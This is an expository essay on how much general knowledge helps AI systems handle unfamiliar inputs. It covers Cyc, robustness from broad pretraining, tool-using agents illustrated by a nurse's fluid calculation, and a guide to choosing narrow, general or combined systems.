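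Lenat and colleagues illustrated analogy by comparing medicine to warfare. Suppose a program has recorded that bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. It also has a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine the enemy, but no medical counterpart. It could generate one by substituting the medical terms, and a doctor who had run out of ideas might find the result useful. Many analogies are worthless, though. Nothing useful follows from the fact that juries have 12 members and shops sell doughnuts by the dozen. Lenat and colleagues thought that analogies work when the similarity has a common cause, and admitted that people often don't know the cause.

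### What became of Cyc

Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to supply this general knowledge. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down what each author had assumed the reader already knew. From an article on smelting, for instance, a reader can infer that coke and ore are worth less than the metal they produce. The team would enter that fact, then generalise it to the rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than their inputs.

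In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum expected Cyc to need fewer than a million entries, each describing one concept, and to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade to build. They expected it then to learn faster by reading, and eventually by doing its own research. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for use after 31 years. *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary circulated on the PlanetKR mailing list, put the work at more than 2,000 person-years and 25 million rules. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the cost at $200 million and judges that the project failed because Cyc never achieved self-directed learning.

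There is little independent evidence of how well Cyc performs. In *Evaluating CYC*, Ernest Davis (2016) explains that its contents are probably almost all true, since people wrote them by hand. It is harder to tell how much is missing, because nobody has a list of all common sense to compare it with. Cyc also had no single task on which outsiders could score it. Its makers had published very few worked examples, and most of those combined simple facts about categories. A public version from 2012 contained 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, but few researchers outside the project used Cyc. Davis thought its customers must have been reasonably satisfied, because they had funded it for 30 years, though outsiders couldn't tell how they used it.

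When Cyc gets a question wrong, Davis would want to know whether the fact is missing, the program can't derive the answer from the facts it has, the derivation takes too long, or the program ranks a wrong answer above the right one. Only a missing fact is a lack of breadth. A direct test of the Breadth Hypothesis would give an expert system increasingly unfamiliar cases, with and without access to Cyc's knowledge. Without such a test, Cyc's history is weak evidence about whether general knowledge makes a system's performance decline more gradually outside its scope, although it is good evidence that the forecast of Cyc's cost was wrong.

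General knowledge can also introduce new errors. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Its builders had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but not that a statue has to keep roughly the same shape to remain a statue.

In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith objected that they treated knowledge as a store of explicit statements. On his view, a statement's meaning depends on its context and on what the person using it is doing. "The patient can go home", for example, means one thing to a surgeon and another to a clerk arranging transport. If Smith is right, adding more statements won't be enough to widen a system's competence, because something still has to connect each one to the situation at hand.

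Cyc's builders dealt with part of this by grouping statements into contexts, so that a statement could be true in one and false in another. Davis cites a finding that the hierarchy of contexts was 50 levels deep in places, and a person or program still had to choose the right context for each case. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) describes a comprehensive store of knowledge like Cyc as still a goal in the field.

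### Training on broad data

Language models acquire general knowledge without anyone entering it fact by fact. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether this makes them more robust. They used seven language datasets to compare older networks with transformers that had first trained on large amounts of general text. The transformers lost much less accuracy when the test data came from a different source. Larger models were not always more robust, but more varied training text could help.

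OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best version scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as a ResNet-101 network trained on ImageNet itself. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and ResNet-101 only 25.2%. Because the two models tied on ImageNet, the gap on sketches is a large gain in effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the variety of the training images accounted for nearly all of the gain and that learning from captions contributed little.

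The pathology models that Yajnik and colleagues compared in 2026 point the same way, though with diminishing gains from size.

These results have two possible explanations. Broad training may teach a model general structure, such as what makes something a dog in any style of picture. Its competence should then decline gradually on styles absent from its training data. Or the broad data may have included many sketches, so that the test no longer lay outside the training distribution. In that case the model can handle more styles, but its performance may still drop just as steeply on styles outside that distribution.

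Researchers can test whether a model trained on broad data does better on sketches because it learned something general or because the data included drawings. They would train one model on pictures that include no drawings, and another on the same number of pictures with drawings left in. If the first still scored close to 60% on sketches, it must have learned something general. If it scored close to 25%, the drawings in the training data were responsible for the gain.

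Two studies by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues come close to this test. For *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, they removed the training images that most resembled the test images. The retrained model did worse on some tests but still did well overall, so near-copies of the test images don't explain most of the gain. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, presented in 2025, they trained models only on natural photographs, and these models did much worse on drawings and other artistic images. Together, the studies suggest that a model can generalise well within a style it has trained on, and that much of its apparent ability to generalise across styles comes from having trained on those styles.

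ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply during 2026. This is some evidence that models learn general structure, since the games are meant to be unfamiliar, but developers can train models on similar games. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a commercial model has learned such structure, because they don't know what was in its training data. A hospital can still reasonably guess that the data included published guidelines and textbook cases but not its private forms and local abbreviations, so the forms and abbreviations are the inputs to test first.

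### One question and a calculator

Lenat and Feigenbaum also considered connecting hundreds of expert systems. They expected this to fail without broad common sense, because each system simplifies the world in its own way and something has to translate between them. A language model can now do much of this translation. It reads a request, passes part of it to a specialised program, and explains the result.

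Suppose a nurse types that a severely dehydrated woman weighs 132 pounds and asks how much intravenous fluid she needs. The model can look up the clinic's guideline and use a calculator. It has to get through four steps:

1. **Choosing the tools.** The model has to recognise that it needs both the guideline and the calculator. If it answers from memory instead, it may use the wrong rule or make an arithmetic error.
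2. **Setting up the sum.** The guideline gives 100 millilitres per kilogram. The model converts 132 pounds to 59.9 kilograms and sends the calculator 59.9 × 100. If it misses the unit, it sends 132 × 100.
3. **Calculating.** The calculator returns 5,990 or 13,200. Either is the correct answer to the sum it received.
4. **Interpreting the result.** The model has to report 5,990 millilitres, or about 6 litres, as the total. It could still give the figure in the wrong unit or present it as an hourly rate.

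To illustrate how much the calculator helps, suppose the model sets up the multiplication correctly 97% of the time, interprets the result correctly 97% of the time, and gets 90% of multiplications right by itself. Without a calculator, it succeeds in 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.90, or about 85%, of cases. If it uses the calculator for 97% of the multiplications and does the others itself, the arithmetic is right 99.7% of the time and the whole answer about 94% of the time. Nearly all the remaining errors come from setting up the multiplication and interpreting the result, which a better calculator can't fix.

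### The case for agents

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that agents with tools are necessary for handling unfamiliar inputs. An input lies beyond their "parameter coverage ceiling" if no practical adjustment to the model's parameters would bring the expected error on that input within a chosen tolerance. They place two kinds of input beyond this ceiling. The first needs information found in neither the model nor any data available for adjusting it, such as yesterday's news or a private document. The second needs exact calculation, such as multiplying very long numbers.

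The argument is convincing for missing information. Retraining on old records cannot supply a laboratory result from this morning, so the system has to look it up. The argument is weaker for calculation. Wang, Liu and colleagues rely partly on experiments from 2023, and the specially designed transformer described earlier could add very long numbers with few errors. Any fixed network will presumably fail on long enough numbers, but a clinic never uses numbers that long. It attaches a calculator because the calculator is cheaper and more reliable, which would be sufficient reason even if networks had no such limit.

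They then prove that tools extend what a system can handle. They count an input as handled if some sequence of tool calls would produce a good answer, and they acknowledge that the result is true by definition. The proof doesn't show that the system will find that sequence. In the nurse's case, a correct sequence exists whether or not the model converts the pounds.

In practice, a system has to recognise that it needs help. Wang, Liu and colleagues require an agent to diagnose how an input is unfamiliar, choose between different responses, use at least one outside resource, and check the result, trying again if the check fails. To save time, they suggest running the full process only when the first step flags an input. But detectors of unfamiliar inputs are often weakest just beyond the edge of a system's competence. If an agent flags 70 of 100 unfamiliar questions and its tools then answer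 90% of those correctly, it gets 63 right. The other 37 fail, and the user gets no warning about the 30 that never reach the tools or the final check. Running the process on every question would avoid this but take longer.

Wang, Liu and colleagues concede that agents fail in new ways. A search can return the wrong document, a tool can give a wrong result, and errors can build up over several steps. But they argue that these failures are easier to see than a model's internal errors, because a person can inspect the document or the calculation. This is an advantage if the person sees them. A nurse who reads only "13.2 litres" may miss the mistake, but has a good chance of noticing it if the screen also shows "132 kg × 100 ml/kg". The clinic should therefore display the calculation, with its units, beside every answer.

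The paper presents no new experiments. It cites the success of models that search, use tools or check their own answers, but acknowledges that many of these meet only some of its four conditions. One condition is that an agent can update its own parameters, which excludes a fixed language model with a calculator. The evidence supports these techniques individually, but the claim for the full combination remains a prediction. Tools can greatly extend a system's competence in the operations they cover, but they make its failures beyond that range less abrupt only if the system detects that it is near its limits.

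### What breadth can cost

A narrow system can be better than a general one. Lenat and Feigenbaum listed tasks for which their hypotheses were useless or even harmful, including any task that already has an adequate algorithm. The fluid calculation is one of these, and a language model can only add ways for it to go wrong. Data from the right setting can also matter more than varied data, as in Seegmiller and Preum's comparisons.

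Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a theory of why gains in one capability may limit gains in others. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. Shu and Wei treat the total size of these steps as a fixed budget, B, and divide it among capabilities according to how strongly the steps affect each one. A capability *i* that receives Wᵢ of the budget improves by between αWᵢ and βWᵢ, apart from small corrections, where α and β are constants.

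Suppose B is 100, α is 0.5, β is 1, and the model has two capabilities:

| Division of the budget | Gain in the first | Gain in the second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 25 to 50 | 25 to 50 |
| 60 and 40 | 30 to 60 | 20 to 40 |
| 80 and 20 | 40 to 80 | 10 to 20 |

Moving from an equal division to 80 and 20 certainly reduces the second gain. Moving to 60 and 40 lowers the guaranteed minimum from 25 to 20, but the actual gain could stay the same or rise. The theorem is about these minimums, so it does not prove that improving one skill always harms another.

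It also depends on three assumptions: capabilities change smoothly with the parameters, no training step makes any of the capabilities under study worse, and each gain stays roughly proportional to its share of the budget. The second assumption rules out a case that developers worry about, in which training on a new task damages an old skill.

Shu and Wei treat interactions between skills separately. Training one skill helps another if both improve with the same parameter changes, and harms it if they need opposite changes. Better reading comprehension, for example, might help a model with both medical notes and contracts. The trade-off holds only without such shared benefits, so anyone using the theory to predict whether a broader model will be worse at a particular job has to measure the interactions first.

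Models can also have different budgets. A specialist that devotes a budget of 100 to one skill has no advantage, on this theory, over a general model that divides 1,000 evenly among ten skills. This may help explain how large companies' general models can match specialised models that had far less training. Shu and Wei also make two predictions that developers could test: enlarging a model without varying its training objective will leave its profile uneven, and adding an objective for a neglected skill will improve that skill.

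### Choosing a narrow, general or combined system

The choice depends heavily on what a narrow system does with cases outside its scope. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 900 are routine and 100 are unusual. A narrow program gets 99% of the routine cases right and all the unusual ones wrong. A general model gets 97% of the routine cases and 80% of the unusual ones right. In the combined system, the general model sends routine cases to the narrow program and refers unusual ones to a doctor, but mistakes five unusual cases for routine ones:

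| System | Wrong answers | Cases referred to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, answers everything | 109 | 0 |
| General | 47 | 0 |
| Combined | 14 | 95 |
| Narrow, refuses every unusual case | 9 | 100 |

The general model beats a narrow program that can't recognise its limits, and loses to one that can, provided that a doctor has time for the referrals. These figures are invented, so a buyer should fill in the same table with results from their own cases. Before that, the scope statement can narrow the choice:

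1. If it can list every acceptable input, and a reliable method exists for all of them, choose a narrow system and make it refuse everything else. Fluid volume by weight and dehydration grade meets this condition.
2. If the inputs are free text or images, but the most important step has an exact method or depends on current facts, choose a combined system. Let the general model read the case, let the specialised program produce the figure, and show the user what passed between them.
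3. If the tasks are too varied to list, choose a general system only where mistakes do little harm or the user can easily check the answer, as with a draft letter.
4. If the tasks are varied, mistakes are serious and nobody can check the answers in time, leave the work to people until someone can narrow it enough to meet the first or second condition.
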